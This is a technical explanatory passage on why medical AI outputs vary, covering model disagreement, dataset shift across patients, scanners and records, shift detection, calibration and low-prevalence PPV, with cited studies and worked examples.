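The measured gain in stability was modest. For one type of network, two single models gave the same result on 95.9% of abdominal CT scans. With two ensembles of ten models each, the second gave the same result as the first on 97.6% of the scans for which the first returned a result. Agreement rose from 95.3% to 97.0% on retinal scans but fell from 89.4% to 87.0% on breast ultrasounds, probably because the second ensemble often abstained where the first had not.

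The effect on errors is easiest to calculate for an ensemble of two models. On a yes-or-no question, two models disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. The first two rows of the following table use the results of Lockfisch and colleagues for one type of network, and the other two rows are calculated from them.

| | Breast ultrasounds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of a single model | 11.5% | About 17% |
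| Cases referred because two models disagree | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| Cases in which both are wrong | 6.2% | About 16% |
| Errors among the cases with a result | 7% | About 16% |

On breast ultrasounds, referring about one case in nine cuts the error rate on the rest from 11.5% to 7%. On X-rays, adding the second model barely lowers the error rate, because both models make nearly all the same mistakes.

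Larger ensembles refer more cases. If each model has a 95% chance of giving a certain patient the result "healthy", two models will disagree about 10% of the time, but at least one of ten will give a different result about 40% of the time. For the breast ultrasounds, an ensemble of ten would refer between 11% of cases, the share on which two models disagree, and 50%, the share on which any of the 50 models disagreed. For the most stable group of blood cell models, the range is 0.4% to 1.2%. The method therefore creates little extra work where models rarely disagree, but could create a lot where they often do. Whether patients benefit also depends on how well doctors judge the referred cases, which the study did not measure.

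Averaging the models' scores would avoid referrals, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar data, since some of the models may fail there. They recommend testing each model for the behaviour the clinic needs, such as stable scores across cameras, and keeping only the models that pass.

A maker could also disclose the disagreement and leave the decision to the clinic. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act supports this approach. The act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include certain medical devices, to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that makers retrain their models, count the conflicting results for each person and give clinics that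 information. The act does not define accuracy or mention predictive multiplicity, so regulators may not share this interpretation.

### Shared errors and real uncertainty

The X-ray results show that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. The 50 models in each group had the same pretrained network, training images and labels, and differed only in the starting values of one layer. If a chest drain or a hospital's image processing predicts the label in those images, all 50 models may use it. Retraining with new seeds can't reveal label errors either, because every run learns from the same labels.

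Models can disagree even when their developers did nothing wrong. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that a training record contains what happened to a patient but not how likely it was. Suppose that 20 training patients with a rare condition each had a 50% chance of relapse. By chance, 7 might relapse, and a model fitted to those outcomes could put the next such patient's risk at 35%. If 13 relapsed instead, the model could put the risk at 65%. With 2,000 similar patients, the share who relapsed would usually be between 48% and 52%.

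George and colleagues estimate how much this luck matters for each patient. They fit a model, use its predicted risks to simulate new outcomes for the training patients, refit the model to those outcomes, and repeat the process many times. The predictions vary most for patients whose risk is near 50% and for those with few similar patients in the data. The researchers suggest withholding predictions for these patients or collecting more data about them. However, the method can miss uncertainty because it simulates outcomes using the same model whose reliability is in doubt.

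More data would bring the models' risk estimates closer together, but a doctor still could not know which of two patients with a 50% risk will relapse. If the treatment threshold is also 50%, models that estimate a patient's risk at 49% and 51% give opposite recommendations even though their estimates are nearly the same. Showing the doctor the estimated risk is then more informative than reporting that the models disagree.

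## How inputs in use differ from training data

Developers train a model on data from the patients, machines and records of particular hospitals in particular years. Clinics then use it elsewhere, or in the same place years later. If the new data differ from the old, the accuracy the developers measured may no longer apply. This can happen even if the model does not rely on shortcuts and retraining it on the same data would produce much the same model.

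### Types of dataset shift

Let X stand for the inputs, such as an X-ray or a set of blood values, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Dataset shift is any difference between this distribution in training and in use:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

There are two ways to break the joint distribution into factors:

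P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(Y given X) is the risk of disease for a patient with given inputs, and P(X given Y) describes what ill and healthy patients look like. The usual names for types of shift depend on which factor changes. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give an example of each:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
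|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model trained on elderly patients is in use with younger ones |
| Prevalence shift, or label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A model trained when a disease was rare is in use during an outbreak |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | New guidelines give the same patient a different diagnosis |

A change in prevalence also changes the risk for given inputs, just as it changes the PPV of an alert. If an opacity appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it (invented figures), a patient with an opacity has a 47% risk of pneumonia when 10% of patients have the disease, and an 84% risk in an outbreak when 40% have it. This still counts as prevalence shift because pneumonia looks the same as before, and anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the risks with a formula. No such formula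 exists for concept shift, and if the definition of the disease has changed, experts may have to label the cases again.

A new scanner is harder to classify. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) treats it as covariate shift, as is common. Strictly, this is correct only if the same pixel values imply the same risk on both scanners. If the new scanner makes all lungs look whiter, an image that would have indicated fluid on the old one may now come from a healthy patient.

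*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) represents the image as X, the disease as Y and the patient's actual anatomy as Z, which the scanner records only imperfectly. An acquisition shift changes P(X given Z), or how the scanner turns anatomy into an image. A population shift changes P(Z), for example through age, diet or genetics. A manifestation shift changes P(Z given Y), or how the disease affects the body. Engineers may be able to undo an acquisition shift by reprocessing the images, but reprocessing can't undo a change in how a disease appears.

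Inputs in use usually differ from training data in several ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tested a skin-condition model trained on images from US clinics. The test images came from Australia and New Zealand, so the patients, the equipment, the prevalence of the conditions and the season all differed.

It is hard to tell from a device's outputs alone whether the prevalence of a disease has changed, the images have changed, or both. If the device suddenly flags twice as many X-rays, more patients may be ill, or a new machine may be producing whiter images. The usual correction for a change in prevalence assumes that the images have not changed, and corrections for a new machine can fail if the prevalence has changed too.

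### Patients

A different mix of patients can change a device's accuracy while it treats every individual image exactly as before. Suppose that a device makes errors on 5% of X-rays from fixed machines and 20% of those from portable ones (again, invented figures). At the hospital that tested it, 90% of X-rays come from fixed machines, so the overall error rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

At another hospital, only 40% come from fixed machines, and the rate is

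0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

This is a covariate shift with an unchanged rule. The overall error rate can rise even when the device becomes more accurate on both kinds of image. If the second hospital had error rates of 4% and 18%, its overall rate would be 12.4%, almost twice that of the first.

If a maker publishes separate error rates for the two machine types, each hospital can calculate the error rate to expect from its own mix of machines. The calculation is valid only if the published rates hold at that hospital. They may not if one hospital uses its portable machines in intensive care and the other uses them on ordinary wards.

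Among patient differences, studies most often check age and ancestry. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on the images of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. They found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity or deprivation. The system did flag women in their fifties and Asian women somewhat too often, but mostly at thresholds outside the range chosen for the services.

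Even this study was too small to settle the question for every group, since only 21 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

Inputs also vary with how patients reach the device. Kelly and colleagues left out apparently healthy women who had no later screening to confirm their status. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who find it hard to attend regularly, but a device in routine use would still score those women when they came. Severity varies with referral too, because a specialist hospital sees cases that other doctors found too difficult or too advanced. Patients can differ even between departments of one hospital. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in some departments than in others.

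### Equipment

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares the effects of a change in patients and a change in equipment. The researchers trained chest X-ray classifiers on images from one scanner and tested them on images from another. They also trained classifiers on images of one sex and tested them on images of the other. Changing the scanner generally affected performance more than changing the sex, although the effect of sex varied more and was harder to predict.

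Switching to a newer imaging machine from the same manufacturer can be enough to change an AI system's outputs. Google's mammography system would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, for further tests, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine. The two machines imaged different women, which may explain some of the gap.

Software inside the scanner also alters the image. Mammography machines reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust contrast to suit the human eye. AI developers usually train on these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw data for long. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 UK machines in 2023 and early 2024. The machines included seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of its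 workstation software. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard dose, and one screening unit seemed to use image processing that no other unit did.

Settings also change over time. Mackenzie and colleagues followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at once. The audit did not run AI on any images, so it measures how much the inputs vary but not how this affects AI outputs. The researchers cite a study in which a software upgrade changed the sharpness of mammograms so slightly that people could hardly see it, yet an AI device began flagging several times as many women for recall. The ranking of patients may stay the same after such a change, but Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that a model's clinical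 performance can drift even when its AUROC does not fall on new equipment.

Other kinds of scan have their own sources of variation. In CT, the reconstruction kernel, a filter applied when the computer builds the image, makes the result smoother or sharper. In MRI, the scanner's maker and the receiving coil both affect the image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC on scans from another manufacturer or protocol.

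Images of tissue slides vary in colour because laboratories stain the slides differently and use different scanners. The patient's body also affects measurements from sensors that touch the skin. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light passed through a finger, so cold hands or dark skin can change the reading even when the oxygen level is the same.

### Image quality and positioning

Two images from one machine can also differ because of how staff took them. A patient may be leaning to one side or breathing out, or the image may be blurred. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on testing medical image models with edited images, lists positioning and printed markings among the effects of different scanners and protocols.

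Some devices reject images outside set limits. Google's system does not process mammograms smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, examinations with missing or extra views, or images of women with breast implants. It also excludes cases in which the first reader asked for new images. Such limits protect patients from some unreliable scores, but the hospital still needs people to read the rejected cases.

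Image-quality problems may be more common in a clinic than in a study of stored images. Kelly and colleagues excluded 7% of the women in their retrospective study and 15% of the cases in a later trial at two working services. Image quality was only one reason for exclusion, so these percentages don't directly measure how common such problems were.

### Records

Inputs from clinical records can change even when the patients and equipment stay the same. Laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre, and a normal value of 1.0 in the first unit is 88 in the second. If a hospital switches from the first unit to the second and nobody updates the device's software, the model receives a number far above anything in its training data. Guan and colleagues call single inputs of this kind anomalies. Anomalies can cause sudden failures, whereas a shift in the whole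 dataset more often causes a gradual decline in performance.

Changes in codes and templates are harder to notice. If a new coding system splits one diagnosis into two, and the device looks only for the old code, patients with the disease appear not to have it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* says revised data standards can cause such errors, and that correcting the error is sometimes enough to restore performance. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions new laboratory hardware as another possible cause of failure.

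Values can also arrive too late for the software to use. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems after deployment. In the two that used emergency and ward records, more and more inputs were missing when the software calculated its score. Most of the additional missing inputs were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and form fields that depended on staff finishing other work.

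A missing test result can be informative because doctors order tests for a reason. Suppose that doctors in an emergency department order a lactate test, which can help to reveal sepsis, for 200 of 1,000 patients. Suppose also that 60 of these 200 patients have sepsis, compared with 16 of the 800 untested patients. The risk is 30% for tested patients and 2% for untested ones. A model could learn to treat a missing result as a sign of low risk without using any lactate values. In effect, it would be using the doctors' judgement, which may rest on things that are not among the model's inputs, such as how ill the patient looked.

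Now suppose the hospital restricts the test to save money. Doctors order it for only 100 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. The other 36 patients with sepsis are among the 900 without a result, so the risk for an untested patient doubles to 4%. The patients are the same as before, but ordering habits alone have changed the risk associated with a missing result, which is a concept shift. Kopanitsa cites evidence that such changes can affect models that predict deterioration even when the mix of patients is fairly stable.

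While a test result is pending, the model may also receive the same input as if nobody had ordered the test, even though a doctor was worried enough to order it. A yes-or-no input for whether the test was ordered avoids this, provided that the hospital's system supplies it in time.

### Changes in medicine

A new treatment can make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose 40% of patients with certain inputs used to die within a month, and a new drug halves that rate. The model still predicts 40% because its inputs are the same, but the true risk is now 20%. New guidelines can have a similar effect by changing whom doctors diagnose or treat.

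Such changes often accompany changes in who is ill. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over that period, both the rate of the condition and its relation to the inputs changed. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became less accurate.

COVID-19 was a more abrupt change. A model trained before 2020 had no examples of the disease, and the pandemic also changed who came to hospital. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the disease emerged, at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The study compared ways of detecting the change in a classifier's inputs and outputs. These can register a change when the classifier's overall performance does not, according to a later summary of the study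 by Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*

Several causes of difference build up over the years. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold of Google's system using images from around 2016, then ran it in two services in late 2023. By then the machines were newer, the human readers recalled fewer healthy women, and the mix of cases was different. The system recalled too many women at the old threshold, but it isn't possible to tell from the study how much each change contributed.

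### Measuring the difference between two datasets

To compare two datasets on a single variable, analysts can use the Jensen–Shannon distance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, use it in software for studying dataset shift. It is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For distributions P and Q, let M be their average. The distance is

√(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)),

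where D(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all categories, with p and m the shares that P and M give to each category.

For the two hospitals with different shares of fixed and portable machines, P is (0.9, 0.1), Q is (0.4, 0.6), and M is (0.65, 0.35). D(P, M) is then 0.242 and D(Q, M) is 0.186. Their average is 0.214, so the distance is √0.214, or 0.46.

This distance does not depend on the device. If a device has an error rate of 5% on one type of machine and 20% on the other, the change in mix more than doubles its overall error rate. The distance is still 0.46 for a device with an error rate of 5% on both types, but its overall error rate stays at 5%.

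An X-ray has too many pixels to compare one by one, so analysts usually pass the images through a network and compare the resulting features. The maximum mean discrepancy is based on the average features of each dataset:

MMD = ‖average of φ(x) in training − average of φ(x) in use‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and the vertical bars stand for the length of the difference between the two averages. If the list is rich enough, the averages match only when the whole distributions match.

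Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. The higher its AUROC, the more the datasets differ. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several methods on artificial shifts. Statistical tests on features from pretrained classifiers detected shifts best, while classifiers that distinguish the datasets helped show what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

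Two random samples of images from the same hospital differ slightly, so a distance between two sets of images needs a baseline for comparison. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) calculated a baseline from 20 batches of 5,000 tissue images, all from three hospitals that used the same scanner. They then measured the distance between the reference images and images from two other hospitals, which used different scanners and stains. Half of the images at every hospital showed tumours, so tumour prevalence could not explain any difference.

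| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, compared with baseline | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with baseline | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUROC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far images are from the reference average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Images from the second hospital were about twice as far from that average as those from the first, yet the model did slightly better on them than on the reference images. The comparison covers only two new hospitals and one research model, but it shows that a larger difference isn't always more harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calls such distances unsigned because they don't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. In its experiments, data on hospital readmissions of people with diabetes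 shifted without harming the model's performance.

Badea and colleagues show that a model's outputs can stay the same despite a large change in its features. They used two chest X-ray networks whose last layer computes 18 outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 features. Because there are far more features than outputs, the features can change in ways that cancel out in every sum. The researchers made six such changes, and all the outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the features detected a shift every time.

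They also tried the opposite, making the smallest feature changes that would move each of five outputs by a fixed amount. In two other networks, the same kind of test detected none of the six changes, although the larger ones made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In the original two networks it detected five of six, so which changes a distance-based test fails to detect depends partly on the model.

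These changes were artificial, but ordinary distortions also gave mixed results. The researchers altered the brightness, sharpness, angle and other properties of X-rays in 30 ways and tested both original networks on each version. The feature test detected a shift in 97% of the 60 combinations, yet calibration improved in 22 of them.

Measuring the distance between input distributions can't detect a pure concept shift. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease and nothing else changes, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the true distance is zero no matter how many of the device's answers are now wrong.

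## How a changed input changes the output

A change nobody can see may reverse some results, even though a large difference between two datasets can leave every result unchanged. The effect on a patient depends on how far the change moves the score and whether the score crosses a threshold.

### Small shifts and thresholds

A logistic regression, which is also the last layer of many networks, computes a weighted sum z and converts it into a predicted probability ŷ. Statisticians call z the log-odds because it equals the logarithm of ŷ / (1 − ŷ). A changed input alters the log-odds, which in turn changes the predicted probability.

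Suppose that a new scanner makes each pixel of a 62,500-pixel image brighter by 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. People would hardly notice. If a simple rule gives the pixels an average weight of 0.00016 (an invented figure), the log-odds rise by

62,500 × 0.01 × 0.00016 = 0.1.

A patient whose score was 0.48 had log-odds of −0.08. An increase of 0.10 raises the log-odds to 0.02 and the score to about 0.505, so at a threshold of 0.5 the device now reports a finding. The same increase moves a score of 0.05 only to 0.055, so that patient's result stays the same.

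With this threshold, the shift changes the result only for patients whose old scores were between 0.475 and 0.5. How many patients that is depends on who the clinic treats, not on the scanner. In screening, where a missed case is serious, the threshold might be 0.05, and the shift would change the result for patients with old scores between 0.045 and 0.05. That range is narrower, but it may contain many more people, because most people in a screening programme have low scores.

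Because the shift is the same for everyone, the ranking of patients and the AUROC do not change, but sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A deep network's response to brightness is less simple, yet a change of scanner can have a similar effect. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* plots the features that one network computed from tissue images on several scanners. The cloud of points kept roughly the same shape on each scanner, which suggests that the main effect was to move all the points together. If every image's features move by the same amount, so does the weighted sum in the last layer. (People can also alter inputs deliberately, using the gradient to find many tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction.)

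A changed input can also lower a model's scores so far that the usual threshold misses most lesions. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested research models that look for lesions in CT slices taken without contrast dye. At a threshold of 0.5, one version found between 0% and 12.8% of the 242 lesion slices, depending on the noise setting, although at some settings it still tended to score lesion slices higher than others. The study also tested new thresholds, chosen to catch at least 90% of lesion slices in the validation data. These did not carry over well to the test data, where they caught at least 97.9% of lesion slices but correctly cleared at most 37.4% of slices without lesions.

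### The same patient, imaged differently

Researchers can separate the effect of the equipment from that of the patients by scanning the same tissue on several machines. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned breast tumour slides from 384 patients at a Stockholm hospital, running every slide through five scanners, two of them the same model. They used 14 pretrained networks, each combined with small classifiers, to predict each tumour's grade and three markers that guide treatment.

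The AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between them. Only the two scanners of the same scanner model gave nearly identical probabilities. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that the sensitivity of a fixed threshold therefore changes with the scanner.

Thiringer and colleagues used kappa to measure how consistently patients were put in the same category across scanners. Kappa is 0 if results agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. The share of patients whose category changes at a given kappa depends on how common positive results are. If half of all results are positive, chance alone produces 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.4 means that results from two scanners differ for 30% of patients.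 If only a tenth are positive, chance produces 82% agreement, and the same kappa means that results differ for about 11%. The lowest kappa was for HER2, a marker that was positive in only 8.8% of patients, so the share there was probably closer to 11%. High agreement doesn't guarantee good performance. A network trained on ordinary photographs had fairly consistent HER2 results but a poor AUROC, probably because it put most patients in the more common category.

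*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) reports how often predictions differed between images of the same patient's tumour. The models predicted the outcome of bowel cancer for 2,875 patients, each with two sections of the same tumour. A British laboratory had cut, stained and scanned one section. A Norwegian laboratory had stained the other, which was slightly thicker, and scanned it on five machines. The predicted category differed in 7% to 10% of same-patient image pairs for six of the eight pretrained networks, in about 14% for another and in about 20% for the last.

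Some of this disagreement could reflect real differences between the two pieces of tissue, but much of it was avoidable. When the researchers trained the classifiers to give similar scores to the same tissue on different scanners, agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight networks, with similar or better accuracy.

A study of prostate biopsies had better results from the start. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 slides from the Kurdistan region of Iraq on three scanners, including a cheap compact one. For all three models tested, agreement between any two scanners, measured by weighted kappa, was above 0.90. In this measure, a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. With six categories, from benign to the highest grade, a change of one grade counts only a twenty-fifth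 as much as a change from one end of the scale to the other. The result therefore rules out frequent large changes but would allow a fair number of small ones.

Differences between scanners can be hidden unless images of the same tissue are compared. *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) scanned 480 tissue regions on five machines. When the images' colours and features were plotted without matching the regions, the scanners overlapped heavily, because the variety of the tissue masked their differences. When each image was plotted by how it differed from a reference scan of the same tissue, most scanners formed separate groups. A model's outlines of cancerous areas overlapped by an average of 85% between scanners, and by 76% for the worst pair.

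CT allows an even cleaner experiment because a computer can build several images from one scan. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial program AVIEW LCS on four versions of the same 300 lung screening scans. The versions differed in slice thickness and in how sharp the reconstruction kernel made the image. The program had to find scans with a "risk-dominant" nodule, the one that determines a person's follow-up. Two radiologists had found such a nodule in 111 scans.

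| Kernel and slice thickness | Scans flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Radiologists' nodule detected | Nodule type correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft, 1 mm | 110 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 50 of 57 |
| Medium-soft, 2 mm | 111 | 74.8% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 43 of 55 |
| Soft, 2 mm | 110 | 74.8% | 85.7% | 84.7% | 32 of 53 |
| Sharp, 1 mm | 52 | 31.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 11 of 62 |

Switching from the medium-soft to the sharp kernel changed the result for at least 58 of the 300 people (19%). The program still detected most of the nodules but misclassified them. After finding and outlining a nodule, it uses a random forest to decide the type from brightness and texture, and a sharper kernel changes the texture. In all four versions of one 69-year-old woman's scan, the program found the same solid nodule, but it labelled the nodule "calcified" in the sharp version. Calcified nodules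 could not count as risk-dominant in this study, so the error removed the nodule from consideration. The radiologists used the sharp kernel to measure nodules, so a hospital could easily send such images to the program.

In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) found a milder effect in a research model that measures nodules. Changing from a soft to a sharp kernel altered the measured diameter by an average of only 0.27 mm. But guidelines recommend different follow-up for nodules above 6 mm and above 8 mm, and 8 of 155 nodules (5.2%) crossed one of these thresholds, in both directions. In a larger sample, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category, but none above 10 mm did. Like the score of 0.48, the nodules most likely to change category were already close to a threshold.

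Two scans with identical settings can differ too. CT divides the body into slices, and a small nodule may lie within one slice or be split between two. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) warns that the chance of detecting a nodule may therefore differ between two scans of the same patient, and that the model's confidence score does not indicate this difference.

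### Inputs beyond the training range

The scans in these experiments were still fairly ordinary. For inputs unlike any training example, the training data may not determine the score at all.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital from the blood creatinine level, c, and all its training patients had levels of 1, 2 or 3 mg/dL. The following two rules fit them equally well:

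Straight rule: z = 1.5c − 3

Curved rule: z = 1.5c − 3 − 0.2(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)

The extra term in the curved rule is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so both rules give these patients risks of 18%, 50% and 82%, and they nearly agree between those levels. But for a patient with severe kidney failure and a level of 6, the extra term is 12, and the straight rule gives a risk of 99.8% while the curved rule gives 0.2%. Both rules have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. A penalty on large weights might favour the straight rule because it is simpler, but that would not be evidence about such patients.

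Both scores appear to show high confidence, even though the training data included no similar patients. A score near 0 or 1 means that z is far from zero, and it does not measure how many similar patients the model was fitted to.

Different types of model respond differently to extreme values. Suppose the laboratory switches measurement units, so that a healthy patient's creatinine of 1.0 arrives as 88. Under the straight rule, z is 129, and the screen would show a 100% risk. A random forest would treat 88 like any other value above its highest cut-off, so its score could be wrong but would not keep rising. In a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero, once an input is extreme enough, increasing it further no longer changes which units are active. From there, z changes at a constant rate as the input grows, and the score usually approaches 0 or 1.

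When a classifier has several categories, their probabilities normally have to add up to 100%. If someone feeds a knee X-ray to a model whose only categories are "pneumonia" and "normal chest", it still divides 100% between them. Guan and colleagues warn that even one extreme laboratory value or unreadable image can produce a confident but wrong prediction.

### When a displayed risk is too high or too low

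A device can rank patients as well as before and still display the wrong risks. Analysts often describe this loss of calibration with a straight line:

true log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

If the scores are well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose instead that a is −0.4 and b is 0.7 at a new hospital. A displayed risk of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the true log-odds are

−0.4 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.57,

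which is a risk of about 64%. The error varies with the displayed risk:

| Displayed risk | True risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 84% |

Because b is less than 1, the displayed risks are too extreme at both ends. This can happen if the new hospital's images are noisier, which makes the same features weaker evidence of disease. The negative a lowers all the true risks relative to the displayed ones. The ranking stays the same, because a higher displayed risk always means a higher true risk.

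The true risk reaches 10% when the displayed risk is only about 7%. Doctors who use these scores to treat patients with a risk of 10% or more would therefore wrongly leave patients with displayed risks between 7% and 10% untreated. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the same scores would cause no errors.

If only the prevalence of the disease changes, b stays at 1 and a is the difference between the new and old log-odds of the disease. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and used at another where 20% do. There, a would be

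ln(0.2 / 0.8) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 0.81,

and a displayed risk of 30% would mean a true risk of 49%. This assumes that sepsis looks the same at both hospitals. For other kinds of shift, a and b have to come from the outcomes of local patients, which can also be used to correct the scores.

Developers rarely report whether their scores are well calibrated. Of the 705 studies of adapted imaging models that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, only 10 provided evidence on calibration or uncertainty. Some developers plan for shifting scores. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.27, based on the training cohort, but a laboratory can refit the threshold to its own cases.

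### The same accuracy where the disease is rarer

A drop in disease prevalence can make most alerts wrong even if the device treats each image as before. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the share of its alerts that are correct (PPV) falls from 50% when 10% of patients are ill to about 8% when 1% are.

The RARE25 challenge provides a real example. It concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that slightly raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly use a camera to examine people with the condition, but few of the images show neoplasia, the abnormal growth that can become cancer. The challenge's report, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), compared models from 11 teams on 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it.

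The winning model had an AUROC of 0.92 on the full test set. At a threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia images, its PPV was 32%. But about 12% of the test images showed neoplasia, far more than in routine surveillance. The organisers therefore kept all the normal images and repeatedly drew small samples of the neoplasia images, to give 100 normal images for each neoplasia image. The winner's median PPV fell to 3.5%, so about 28 of every 29 alerts were false, and no team reached 4%.

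Nearly all of this drop comes from the lower share of neoplasia images. A PPV of 32% on the full test set implies a specificity of about 73%. With that specificity and a ratio of 100 to 1, the expected PPV is 3.3%, close to the figure the organisers found. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because it does not change how the images are ranked. To reach a PPV of 20% while still catching 90% of neoplasia images, a model would need a specificity of about 96%.

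The PPV in routine use could differ from these figures. The organisers chose each threshold using the test images, whereas a device on the market has to use one chosen in advance. They also counted images rather than patients, and a doctor may take several images of the same spot.

The second-placed team's model had an average AUROC of 0.95 in cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch centres, but only 0.77 on a separate set of images during development. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so other differences must have contributed to the drop, such as differences in the patients or in how doctors at different centres take the images.

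### Missing and outdated values

Models that use clinical records need a number for every input, so the software has to put something in an empty field. What it puts there can matter more than any change in the patient. Suppose that each additional unit of lactate in the blood raises a sepsis model's log-odds by 0.5, and that a patient whose current lactate is 6 has a score of 62%. If the software uses another number instead, the score changes as follows (all figures are invented):

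| Lactate value the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| 6, the current value | 62% |
| 2, measured the evening before | 18% |
| 1.5, the value of a typical patient | 15% |
| 0, because the software reads an empty field as zero | 8% |
| 999, the hospital's code for "not measured" | 100% |

The patient is equally ill in every row. The old and typical values are the hardest to notice because they look like ordinary measurements. A value of 0 or 999 is easier to catch, since a range check can reject it before it reaches the model.

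The direction of the error depends on the input. Replacing a missing lactate value with zero makes the patient seem healthier. Doing the same with blood pressure would make the patient seem much sicker, because very low blood pressure is a sign of severe sepsis.

Such devices routinely use old measurements. In the sample case for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the platelet count was eleven hours older than the temperature. Platelet counts usually change more slowly than temperature, so this may be harmless, but the same delay for lactate could hide a rapid decline in the patient's condition. Makers can reduce this risk by setting a maximum age for each input and withholding the score when an essential one is missing, as the ImmunoScore does for twelve of its inputs.

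### Images that the device refuses

An imaging device can also withhold its result, for example if the image is too dark or blurred. The patient then gets no answer instead of a possibly wrong one.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how 11 clinics in Thailand used Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, and where nurses often photographed patients' eyes in poor lighting. The system rejected about a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, which could mean another trip, and nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

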